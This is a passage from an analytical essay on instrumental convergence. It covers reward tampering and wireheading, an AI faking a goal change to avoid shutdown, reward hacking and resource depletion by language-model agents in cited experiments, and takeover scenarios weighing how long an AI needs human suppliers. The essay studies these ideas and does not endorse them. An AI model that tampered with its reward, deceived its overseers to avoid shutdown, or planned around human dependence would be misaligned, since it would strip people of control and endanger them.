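The agent that collects rocks is another realistic agent. As the theorem guarantees, it never tampers with its function to get easy reward, but it still fails at the task because it protects the designers' mistake. The agent that ignores later changes resembles the ignorant agent. Ignoring changes was dangerous in the earlier paper, but here it lets the user correct the goal.

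Ignoring later changes of goal is still dangerous in the factory. The agent accepts the staples update for a reward of 1 because it scores its future as though it would go on making paperclips. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave designers to decide whether it matters more that the agent guards its function against accidents or lets people change it. Among standard algorithms, Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes of goal, while some versions of SARSA, a similar method that values each state by the action the agent actually takes there, may allow for them.

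The agent that estimates what the user intends can plan for a correction before it arrives. It treats the user's instructions as evidence, so it has reason to seek good evidence and gains nothing from a false instruction. But it may go too far to get that evidence, for example by forcibly interrogating the user. It may also dismiss a real correction if its designers gave it a wrong account of how people's instructions relate to what they want. In a related design, the agent works out which function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then pursues that function. This agent gains nothing by manipulating the user, but it may ignore any correction that the harmless policy would not have prompted.

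All of these results depend on assumptions about the factory as well as the agent. For an agent that allows for later changes, the only reason to influence its function is to preserve it, provided that:

- the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, so nobody else responds to what the function contains;
- the function reveals nothing about how the world will develop;
- each function scores states of the world, and not which function the agent has.

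The first of these fails whenever suppliers can see what the agent wants and deal with it accordingly.

### Changing what the function sees

An agent can leave its reward function untouched and still corrupt its input. Suppose the function gives a reward of 1 for each paperclip that a camera records leaving the line. The agent stops the line and tapes a photograph of 1,000 paperclips over the lens. Its present function, which hasn't changed, assigns this future a value of 100,000. A realistic agent would tape up the photograph for the same reason it refused the rewrite.

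Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016 that their theorem doesn't cover this case. Their chess agent wouldn't rewrite its function, but it might still alter the chess program to report a win. In the 2021 paper's example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Sharing a camera with the reward function discourages the trick somewhat, since an agent that blocks the camera may miss things it needs to see. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can block that one and still see.

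Bill Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that taped a photograph over the lens would know that the line had stopped, so its beliefs would contain no new paperclips and it would get 0. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe how it could fail if retraining changes the way the agent's model encodes them. For example, the model might record 90% confidence that a machine works as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. The function would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before, although nothing in the factory had changed. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its model of the world along with its goal.

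### Agents that maximise the signal

"Wireheading" covers both taping over the lens and rewriting the function, since in each case the agent takes control of its reward instead of doing the task. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an agent that wireheads is still pursuing its original goal, which people had misidentified. On their account, the agent always wanted a high number in its own memory, and making paperclips was a way to get it until the agent found an easier way.

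AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, receives its reward as an input, like everything else it observes, and its objective is to maximise the sum of its rewards. If it can find a way to send itself the maximum reward signal, doing so serves that objective, and goal preservation only strengthens its incentive.

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the problem extends to advanced agents that learn their goals from reward. In their example, a box displays a number that measures how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads. It can test which is true by putting a piece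 of paper with a high number in front of the camera.

The factory agent has a strong incentive to try. Suppose it assigns only a 1% probability to a false image bringing a reward of 1,000 per step, and that testing this takes one step of production. At γ = 0.99, its expected discounted reward is 100 if it never tests and about 1,088 if it does. Testing is worthwhile at any probability above roughly one in 100,000. If the test works, the agent maximizes its reward by keeping the false image in place for as long as possible, so people who might remove it are a threat to that reward.

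This argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, and that it plans sensibly when it is unsure which of them is true. It also assumes that the agent does not start out with a strong bias against the hypothesis about the camera, and that the agent loses little by testing that hypothesis. Finally, the agent must have enough ways of acting on the world to seize the signal, and be able to beat anyone who tries to stop it. Capping the reward removes most of the gain in the factory, but the agent still has a reason to make the reward more secure.

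Turner accepts that AIXI would pursue reward but doubts that real trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. An agent that has come to want paperclips doesn't treat its reward as a clue to an unknown goal, so the two hypotheses about the camera make no difference to what it wants. Neither argument establishes whether training produces that kind of agent, which is the question behind the tests of reward-seeking.

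### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that instrumental rationality favours the realistic agent. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025) distinguishes choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely on rationality about means, and the paper argues that an agent never violates that kind of rationality by dropping its goal.

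Suppose the agent accepts the staples update on Monday and makes staples on Tuesday. On Tuesday it does nothing to make paperclips, but it no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. On Monday it still had the goal, but Tuesday's paperclips weren't due yet. So the agent is never failing to achieve a goal that it has at the time.

Critics reply that the agent makes its mistake on Monday, when it accepts the update. It wants there to be paperclips on Tuesday, yet it chooses something it knows will prevent them. An agent is irrational when it fails to take a necessary step toward its goal, and keeping the goal is normally a necessary step. Failing to reach the goal isn't enough to make an agent irrational, since that can happen through bad luck.

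*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* anticipates this reply and makes an exception for changes to an agent's goals. An agent that cancels Tuesday's wire delivery on Monday, but still wants paperclips on Tuesday, has set itself up to fail at a goal it will have. Giving up the goal on Monday doesn't have this effect, because the agent will no longer want paperclips when none are made.

The disagreement is partly about what an agent with a goal is trying to do. An agent that only wants to avoid steps on which it wants a paperclip and doesn't make one can keep or drop the goal, since the number of such steps is zero either way. If the agent instead wants to maximize discounted paperclips at γ = 0.99, it does better by keeping the goal, which gives a total of 100 rather than 0. The agent in the argument for holding back compares discounted totals, so the critics are right about that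 agent. Southan, Ward and Semler are right that having a goal doesn't by itself require an agent to make this comparison.

Some critics suspected that the paper was about hedonistic agents, or agents that care only about the present step. Southan denied both. The paper claims only that dropping a goal isn't irrational. It doesn't predict that AI systems will drop their goals, and it accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The claim is compatible with Gallow's finding of a bias towards preserving desires, because an agent can be more likely to keep a goal without being required to keep it. It also allows that developers may have reasons unrelated to rationality for building agents that score the future by their present goals, for instance that such agents are more useful.

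### Changing a goal in order to serve it

A realistic agent can also have a good reason to change its goal if other people can see what the goal is. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip-making AI that realises its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it could do so safely. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

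Suppose the factory agent has a 50% chance of being switched off at once if it wants only paperclips. Keeping its goal is then worth 50 at γ = 0.99. If it changes its goal, the programmers leave it running, but it spends some of its time doing what they want and makes 0.7 paperclips per step. That is worth 70 by its original function, so it makes the change. Pretending to change would be worth 100 if nobody noticed. If the programmers switch off an agent they catch pretending, a real change is better when the chance of being caught is above 30%.

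Miller and colleagues give three conditions that likely cover most such changes: the agent expects the change to serve its old function better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its function. An AI that quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else doesn't meet the second condition, so it would probably keep its goal. This is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that nobody responds to what the function contains.

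An agent can gain more than trust by changing its own goals. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get that much, unless it meets another agent like itself. An agent that visibly hates giving in to blackmail will attract fewer blackmailers. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies could even change itself so that green paperclips harm it. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the total number of paperclips.

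An agent might pretend that a goal change is permanent by making a real change but hiding a virus near its code that later restores the old goal. Once changed, the agent would not want the old goal back, so it would spend resources searching for the virus. Potential partners would also worry about a hidden virus, which makes the change less valuable.

A series of changes can also end in disaster for an agent's original goal, even if the agent approves each one by the utility function it has at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, each adopting a function that gives half its weight to each product. Suppose this raises the output of each product from 100 to 120. They unexpectedly meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 40 of each product,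 worth 40 by their shared function. Giving in would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, worth 150. They give in, and the former paperclip maximizer now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

The paperclip maximizer could have protected itself by adding a clause to its new function that forbids any later change that scores worse under the original function. Without that clause, scoring by present goals protects only the agent's current goal, which may already have moved away from the one its designers gave it. Miller and colleagues expect agents in fiercely competitive environments to give up almost all of their original goals to influence one another.

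### Building an agent with other goals

An agent that builds a stronger agent with different goals can lose control of its future, even if it doesn't change itself. The paperclip-making AI in Gans's model limits its own power to avoid this.

The setting is a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. The paperclip AI starts out with no strength. If it can turn resources directly into strength, and each increase brings in more resources than it uses, it keeps going until it is stronger than every human and takes everything, which is the paperclip catastrophe. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power.

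The specialist does not share the goal of making paperclips. It wants more resources than the paperclip AI and everyone weaker hold combined, and it will be strong enough to take them. It would spend everything on gaining more power and leave nothing for paperclips. Gans concludes that no AI, except one that itself specializes in power, would switch on such a specialist. This includes an AI that does research for the paperclip AI, which could otherwise switch on the specialist even though the paperclip AI would not.

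The conclusion depends on the new agent being certain to have different goals. Suppose the factory agent can build a successor that makes 10 paperclips per step if it shares the agent's goal, and takes over the factory and makes none if it doesn't. If the successor starts at once, building it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a shared goal is above 10%, however patient the agent is. If construction stops production for 50 steps, that chance must be above 16.5% at γ = 0.99 and above 10.5% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9, the agent wouldn't build even a successor that was certain to share its goal.

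So an agent that can't control what its successors want has a reason to restrain itself, but it loses that reason as it gets better at building successors it can control. An AI that solved the control problem for its own successors could accumulate power in the way Gans's model rules out, even if people hadn't solved the problem for that AI.

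## Look at how agents treat their own supplies in tests

Researchers have put many agents in positions where they can gain now by damaging or using up something they will need later. Some of the agents hold back and many don't, but an agent that wrecks its own supplies may have done so for any of four reasons:

1. Destruction brought the higher return.
2. The agent did not foresee the loss.
3. Competitors would have taken the resource anyway.
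4. The agent lost track of its task.

If an agent melts its factory because melting pays more, or because a rival is about to seize the factory, premise 3 is false and the argument predicts the melting. If the agent melts it because of poor foresight, premise 2 is false. An agent that has lost track of its task may nominally satisfy all three premises and still fail to act on them.

### History: game-playing agents

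The earliest examples date from 2016 and 2017 and involve small agents trained only on the game they played. OpenAI trained one on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets and not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to keep hitting them. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. The fires took away no points and didn't stop it circling, so the loss in premise 3 was zero. The boat is therefore a poor example of an agent that destroys itself for reward, though people often cite it as one.

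*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that gave up a life to earn more points. It played Road Runner, in which a bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote that chases it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent learned to let the coyote kill it at a precise moment on level 1. The game then sent it back to repeat part of that level, where it earned more than it could on level 2, which takes a long time to master. Dying gave a higher return only because the agent was so bad at level 2. Similarly, an agent that runs its factory badly has less to lose by melting it, even if a better operator could make a fortune with the factory.

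The same researchers tried to deter destructive actions with a penalty larger than the most reward an agent could earn in a whole episode. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the penalty applied to moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The agent learned to avoid this most of the time but never stopped completely. After it had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move still drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. When it always chose its most likely move, it attempted the forbidden one about 8 times per 100 episodes while it was still learning, and not at all after the researchers switched learning off.

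The agent kept forgetting how bad the mistake was and had to repeat it from time to time to relearn this. Premise 3 was true by a wide margin, but the agent's foresight consisted of remembered penalties, so premise 2 stopped being true whenever the memory faded.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a supply that regrows. Agents collected apples in episodes of 1,000 steps, again with a discount factor of 0.99. An empty spot had a 1% chance per step of growing a new apple if one or two apples remained nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. If none remained, the patch stayed bare until the episode ended.

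Suppose one apple is left, with four empty spots around it. If the agent leaves it alone, the patch grows about 0.04 new apples per step. That future growth is worth about 4 apples to a patient agent (γ = 0.99) and about 0.4 to an impatient one (γ = 0.9). Eating the last apple is worth 1, so only the patient agent does better by leaving it. But if somebody else has a 10% chance of taking the apple at each step, leaving it is worth only about 0.3 even to the patient agent.

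The trained agents behaved much as we would expect from this calculation. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably on a map so small that a player moving at random sometimes took every apple. On a larger map, several agents learning together did well at first because they were too unskilled to do much damage. After about 900 episodes, they were skilled enough to take every apple by halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

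The lone agent had no rivals, but it also had a different map, so this comparison doesn't prove that competition caused the collapse. A further experiment on the large map gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave one of twelve agents a beam that removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps. That agent drove the others out of a small territory, generally kept the apples there growing, and earned more than they did, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the map. All twelve learned by the same method, but only the agent with the beam could count on still having its apples later.

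### Language models in small worlds

A language model's training text covers alcohol, fire and overfishing, so the model might predict a loss it has never experienced. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a 2017 set of grid puzzles for reinforcement learning agents into text. They gave each model a map, its position and the four possible moves, and the model had to infer the goal and the rewards. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps.

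The puzzle most similar to the furnace case is Whisky Gold. On its way to a goal, the agent can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which most of its moves are random. Four models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9 points. The researchers put the maximum at about 45 and regard the puzzle as nearly solved, but the scores aren't good evidence of restraint. GPT-5-mini's 47.9 is above the supposed maximum, and one way to score higher than is possible without the whisky is to drink it and still reach the goal. To tell whether the models held back, we would need a count of how often each one drank. The models also couldn't know what the whisky would do until they tried it, so drinking it wouldn't show that a model put the small reward ahead of reaching the goal.

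Boat Race is a simplified relative of CoastRunners in which an agent earns reward by crossing arrows around a circuit in the right direction. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth over a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. GPT-5-mini was new to the task, and its loop was a mistake rather than a clever exploit, averaging 9.4 points of reward against 24.1 for the laps. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the reward, and these learned a version of the loop that earned about 22 points, nearly as much as the laps.

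In a third puzzle, Island Navigation, each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent either reaches its goal or walks into the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. Negative rewards can cause this termination bias, since drowning on the third step gives a total of −3 and wandering for all 50 steps gives −50. Reaching the goal was worth about 45, but these models hadn't found a better policy than drowning. They also treated the water as the goal, probably because both end the episode. One run of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to reach the goal, but the result didn't hold across runs.

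As in Road Runner, the agent died because it lacked the skill to survive. Larger models not trained on the puzzle scored between 43.7 and 46.0 on it. So a tester who sees an agent destroy itself should first check whether it can do the task.

### Supplies that several models share

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake for up to 12 months. Each agent's reward is its own catch. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, unless fewer than 5 tons are left, in which case the stock collapses.

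Together the agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake without shrinking it, which gives each of them 120 tons over the year. If they empty the lake at once, each gets 20 tons. An agent that owned the lake alone and could keep using it indefinitely would conserve it at any monthly discount factor above 0.5.

Most of the models still used up the supply within two months, both in the lake scenario and in two equivalent ones with grass and clean water. GPT-4o did best, keeping the supply going for the full year in 53% of runs. It averaged 66 tons per agent, while the weakest models averaged 20.

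Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor foresight. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the supply would shrink next month. The average run then lasted four months longer. Models that were better at calculating a sustainable catch also kept the supply going longer. When models had to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable one only about 30% of the time.

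*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) offers the same explanation only as a possibility, and this caution seems right. The added sentence tells the agents about the loss, but it also gives all five the same number to aim for, so each has more reason to expect restraint from the others. That matters because any agent can take everything in the lake. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the supply by 22% more, and a single greedy newcomer lowered GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%. The experiment therefore supports both poor foresight and competition as causes, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

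Newer models are less greedy but can still empty the lake. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the same fishery with an added need: an agent that gets less than 7 tons in a round, and has no savings to cover the gap, leaves the game for good. With a full-sized lake, the five agents need 35 tons a round and can safely take 50. These are the results over 12 rounds when the agents could talk but not make binding rules:

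| Model | Runs in which nobody starved | Average rounds before the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 12.0 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, so small differences mean little. In GovSim's first version, a single agent often took more than the whole group could safely take: GPT-4o did so in 11% of its choices and Qwen-110B in 47%. In Rehm's runs this happened in at most about 1%. But moderate catches can also empty the lake. If five agents each take 12 tons from a full lake, 40 tons remain and double to 80. After the next round of fishing and doubling there are 40 tons, and the third round's catch empties the lake.

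Agents can also fail by protecting their supply so strictly that they don't survive, as happened with Mistral Large 3. Its agents never overfished as a group, and the lake lasted all 12 rounds, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end.

Rehm also shrank the lake until it could supply only 28 tons a round, and at least one agent starved in every run without binding rules. This is weak evidence about foresight, because an agent that needs 7 tons to survive the round gains nothing by leaving those fish for the next one. In a separate experiment, models voted on a law that would remove one named agent. Under this scarcity, they accepted their own removal in 34% of votes. That rose to 91% after one added sentence about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% after one telling them to act in their own interest. The argument for holding back assumes that what the agent cares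 about is already settled, but one sentence largely determined whether these models put their own survival first.

Competition and impatience can produce the same behavior, and one experiment tries to separate them. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared store of electricity that refilled fastest when half full. Each agent's goal was to keep its own power on throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the whole group's future capacity, but the agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

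When the store could refill as fast as the agents needed, all three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) preserved it. In the scarcest condition, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round and the store could replace at most 9.2. Each agent could have closed the gap by cutting its night-time use by about 5%. Instead, all three models drained the store below half by rounds 5 to 7, and later had to buy more power from the grid.

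The researchers then calculated what four selfish agents would do if each chose its best policy given the others' policies. At γ = 0.95 they preserved the store even in the scarcest condition, and at γ = 0.90 they ran it down. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain the result, because sufficiently patient competitors would have held back. The table shows how far the store fell below half full, as an average fraction over the run:

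| | Need slightly above the refill rate | Need 20% above it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Calculated agents at γ = 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Calculated agents at γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Grok-4.3 matches the calculated agents at γ = 0.90 almost exactly, but it may not discount the future at that rate. An agent that gives full weight to later rounds and overestimates how fast the store refills could behave the same way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues claim only that the groups behave like impatient optimisers. All the models in this experiment and in Rehm's are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

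### Long runs

An agent that runs a business alone has no competitors, but it can still fail because the run is long. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model starts with $500, orders stock from suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee for its vending machine. Each task is simple, and the agent gains nothing by ruining the business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. When runs went wrong, the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered.

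These agents lost their supplies even though they had no incentive to destroy them. A model that can explain that an empty machine sells nothing may still leave the machine empty because it mistakenly believes a delivery has arrived. All three premises can be true of such an agent at the start of the run, and it can still stop acting on them by the middle.

*BioBlue* (2025) tested models on simple tasks that run for many steps. In some, the model must keep a quantity near a target, where too much is as bad as too little. Models often managed this for a while, then began to increase the quantity without limit or dropped all but one of several goals, and they usually didn't switch back. This resembles the paperclip maximizer, but slipping into maximising is different from calculating that it is best. The models' early success shows that they understood the target.

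*UltraHorizon* (2025) suggests how an agent might get stuck like this. Its analysis of failed runs found that agents fix on early patterns or assumptions and keep to a narrow range of familiar actions, even when these work badly. In three environments, the model GLM-4.5 made steadily less varied choices as the run went on.

The goal can also disappear from the agent's records. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, treats a silent shift in an agent's objective as a separate problem from actions that become less accurate. Agents often condense their notes to save space, and a method that keeps only what the current work needs may discard a safety rule that hasn't come up for a while. In the factory, the agent could easily lose a note that melted machines can't be replaced, because the note matters only when somebody offers 50 paperclips for the metal.

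### Telling the causes apart

A final score rarely shows what caused the result. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which language models run vending operations, makes this point about business simulations and lists newer ones that trace gains and losses to particular actions. Suppose a shop's score is the cash it holds on the last day. Its shelves could be empty that day because the agent forgot to reorder, or because it sensibly stopped buying stock it would have no time to sell.

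A tester has to change one thing at a time to find the cause. Suppose rewards aren't discounted and the factory agent knows that 200 steps remain, but it melts the machines for 50 paperclips when running them would have made 200.

| What the tester changes | Likely cause if the agent now holds back |
|---|---|
| Lowers the reward for melting from 50 to 10 | It gives too little weight to later paperclips |
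| Tells the agent that melting will end production | It had not foreseen the loss |
| Removes rivals who could seize the factory | It expected to lose the factory anyway |
| Makes the same offer in a fresh run, with 200 steps left | It had lost track of its task |

The best way to vary the reward is to raise the offer until the agent accepts, then compare the accepted offer with the threshold the formula predicts. With no discounting, the agent should accept anything above 200 when 200 steps remain, and anything above 400 when 400 remain. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.95 will accept anything above about 20 in both cases. If the size of the offer makes no difference, the agent probably isn't comparing returns.

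A tester can't tell impatience from competition just by looking at which offers an agent accepts. A constant risk of losing the factory works like extra discounting, so if rivals have a 5% chance of seizing it at each step, an agent with no discounting accepts the same offers as a lone agent at γ = 0.95. To tell the two apart, the tester has to remove the rivals or give the agent a share that nobody else can touch, as the beam did in the apple game. The energy experiment could remove the rivals by using one agent and a store a quarter of the size. *Vending-Bench* now has a version that lasts a simulated year and another in which several agents compete, each with its own machine, so testers could compare how a model treats its stock with and without rivals.

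It is harder to vary only what the agent knows, because a warning may also reveal what the tester hopes to see. A model that stops melting machines after reading that production will end might have learned something about the furnace, or it might have guessed that its grader wants restraint. The measurements of reward-seeking examine this second possibility. To help separate the two, the tester can add a second factory where the machines return intact on the next step, with an equally prominent note saying so. An agent that uses the information will melt the machines in the second factory and spare them in the first, while an agent that is only trying to look careful will probably spare both. The tester can also ask the agent to predict the outcome before it chooses. If it correctly predicts the loss and still melts the machines, a lack of foresight doesn't explain its choice.

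Rehm's voting experiment shows how informative such changes can be. The researcher added one note at a time and kept the law, the lake and the form of the ballot the same. Explaining the shortage of fish barely changed how readily models voted to remove another agent, so they probably weren't holding back because they didn't know about the shortage. A note that removal required evidence and a prior warning lowered approval by 28 percentage points, while a note that the removed agent would die lowered it by only 10.

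The length of a run needs similar care, because a longer run usually changes two things at once. It leaves more steps to come, which makes the factory more valuable, and it puts more steps behind the agent, which gives it more chances to lose track of its task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) builds families of tasks that need more and more steps, to find where agents fail, but the furnace test needs to separate these two effects. The tester can do this by offering the furnace at step 10 and at step 5,000, with 200 steps remaining each time. If the agent refuses early and accepts late, the return from running the line can't be the reason, because it is 200 in both cases.

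An agent may also have several of these problems at once, and then fixing only one won't change what it does. A model that overlooks the loss and also expects a rival to seize the factory will keep melting the machines if the tester only warns it of the loss or only removes the rival. The tester would wrongly rule out both causes unless some runs included the warning and also removed the rival.

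## Estimate how long the agent needs its suppliers

The best-known application of the argument for holding back is to an advanced AI that could kill everyone. Its suppliers are the people who generate its power, make its chips and repair its machines. Even if the AI cared nothing for people, it might hold back because it couldn't run without them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, responds in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* to Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of a conflict in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.) The group argues that if this happened today, the AI would lose as well, because people run the power plants and replace the parts that break. The group estimates that the AI's chips last about five to seven years,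 and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and engineers pass on much of the knowledge by apprenticeship.

An AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of that without trying, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still have to learn each trade. The AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own power grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

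That last reply assumes the practice would look suspicious, but it may look like ordinary business. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, predicts that chip plants and AI companies will race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work, because automation will be faster and cheaper. If she is right, the AI will learn the skills on the job, with its owners' encouragement.

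AI Impacts also argues that an AI that doesn't care whether it survives probably has no long-term goals, and therefore has less reason to seize everything. But an agent can destroy its suppliers without wanting to seize anything. A short-sighted AI might wreck the grid for an immediate gain, just as the factory agent at γ = 0.9 melts its machines. AI Impacts accepts that a kind of murder-suicide remains possible.

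One reader commented that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many. The reader thought the post overstated the AI's difficulties because its author hadn't tried to solve them from the AI's side.

### A machine that needs looking after

The standard mathematical account of why an AI would take people's resources leaves out the agent's dependence on its suppliers. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score.

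A "cheap lunch" is a plan that eventually returns all the resources it uses and yields extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than went into making them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region where people live, and a cheap lunch there would let it get a better result elsewhere than it could without outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region. The agent may do the same even if it cares a little about the region. For example, if the extra resources add 30 to the score elsewhere, and the best and worst states of the region differ by only 20, the agent still takes the resources.

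In their toy example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, ruining it for good, to get one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s to fix elsewhere, it burns every digit there except perhaps one. If it cares about the region, it burns digits or sets them to 1 until at most one 0 is left. In both cases it overwrites whatever pattern the region's inhabitants wanted.

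The agent in this model will trade with people only while trade yields more than taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it's reasonable to expect trade as long as the AI isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that the model leaves out three facts that matter in combination: a real agent has an incomplete picture of the world, it is made of physical parts, and the parts break. Neyer, who once worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, describes the AI as more delicate than any animal. It needs processors, cables, pumps, fans and a power plant, and if international trade collapsed, it might be unable to buy the one kind of processor that fits.

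Such an agent has to know what it depends on. If it overlooks a dependency, it may take apart something that keeps it alive, which is far worse than leaving some resources unused because it counted too many dependencies. Neyer therefore concludes that the safest course is to support all the complex agents around it, including people.

Suppose the agent in the factory finds a generator that it could scrap for 5 paperclips, with a 10% chance that doing so would stop the factory for good. At γ = 0.99 the factory is worth 100 paperclips, so the expected loss is 10 and the agent leaves the generator alone. But if the agent can first trace where the power goes, there is a 90% chance that it will learn the factory doesn't need the generator, and scrap it. Uncertainty therefore protects people only until the AI has worked out which suppliers it needs, and an AI that depends on suppliers has a strong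 reason to find out.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their agent is practically omniscient and separate from its world. They expected the conclusion to hold for less perfect agents, as long as those agents were powerful enough to find a way to strip the region.

### Can the AI rely on copies of itself?

An AI might protect itself from breakdowns by running copies in other places, but Neyer sees a danger in that too. Two copies in two data centres may each conclude that the other has malfunctioned, with nobody to settle the matter. Gans's paperclip AI has a similar problem with the specialist it considers too risky to switch on.

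Richard Ngo replied that an AI might not fully trust its copies but would trust them far more than the rest of the world. Ngo could also imagine an AI solving most of the problems in the essay. Aaro Salosensaari thought this too quick, because a copy kept elsewhere would need a second data centre, and its goals might change while it pretended to cooperate. Checking that the copy still had the right goals would be much like the alignment problem, which people find very hard.

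Donald Hobson pointed out that the AI in Neyer's essay is inconsistent. It supposedly won't copy itself because even an exact copy would be too dangerous, yet it willingly depends on people whose goals are entirely different from its own. Three copies could also settle disputes by majority vote. The objection is fair, because anything that makes copies unreliable over time applies at least as strongly to people, although people have the advantage of already running the power plants.

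Hobson's further claims are weaker. Hobson supposes that the AI will soon consist of nanomachines with about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of breaking down. Such an AI would not need suppliers, but the two sides disagree about whether and when it could exist.

### Sudden killing and gradual automation

Ngo's main reply was that Neyer had a good argument against suddenly killing people but not against gradually automating all their work. Automation happens by default, because people are cheap now but won't always be the cheapest option. It also reduces people's power over the future, which suits an AI whose goals conflict with theirs.

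Neyer welcomed the distinction and agreed that an AI would sustain people only until it had replaced them. To detect gradual replacement, Neyer suggested watching for a sealed data centre whose machines repair everything inside it and which needs only discarded electronics from outside. Such a data centre would be a serious warning sign, and in 2022 it was still far off.

Neyer doubted, though, that robots would ever be much cheaper than people. A person runs on about 90 watts, is made of abundant materials, heals and reproduces, and can unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network with the same body. Google had found it very hard to get a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably. An AI takes a risk if it rebuilds a working supply chain out of scarcer materials.

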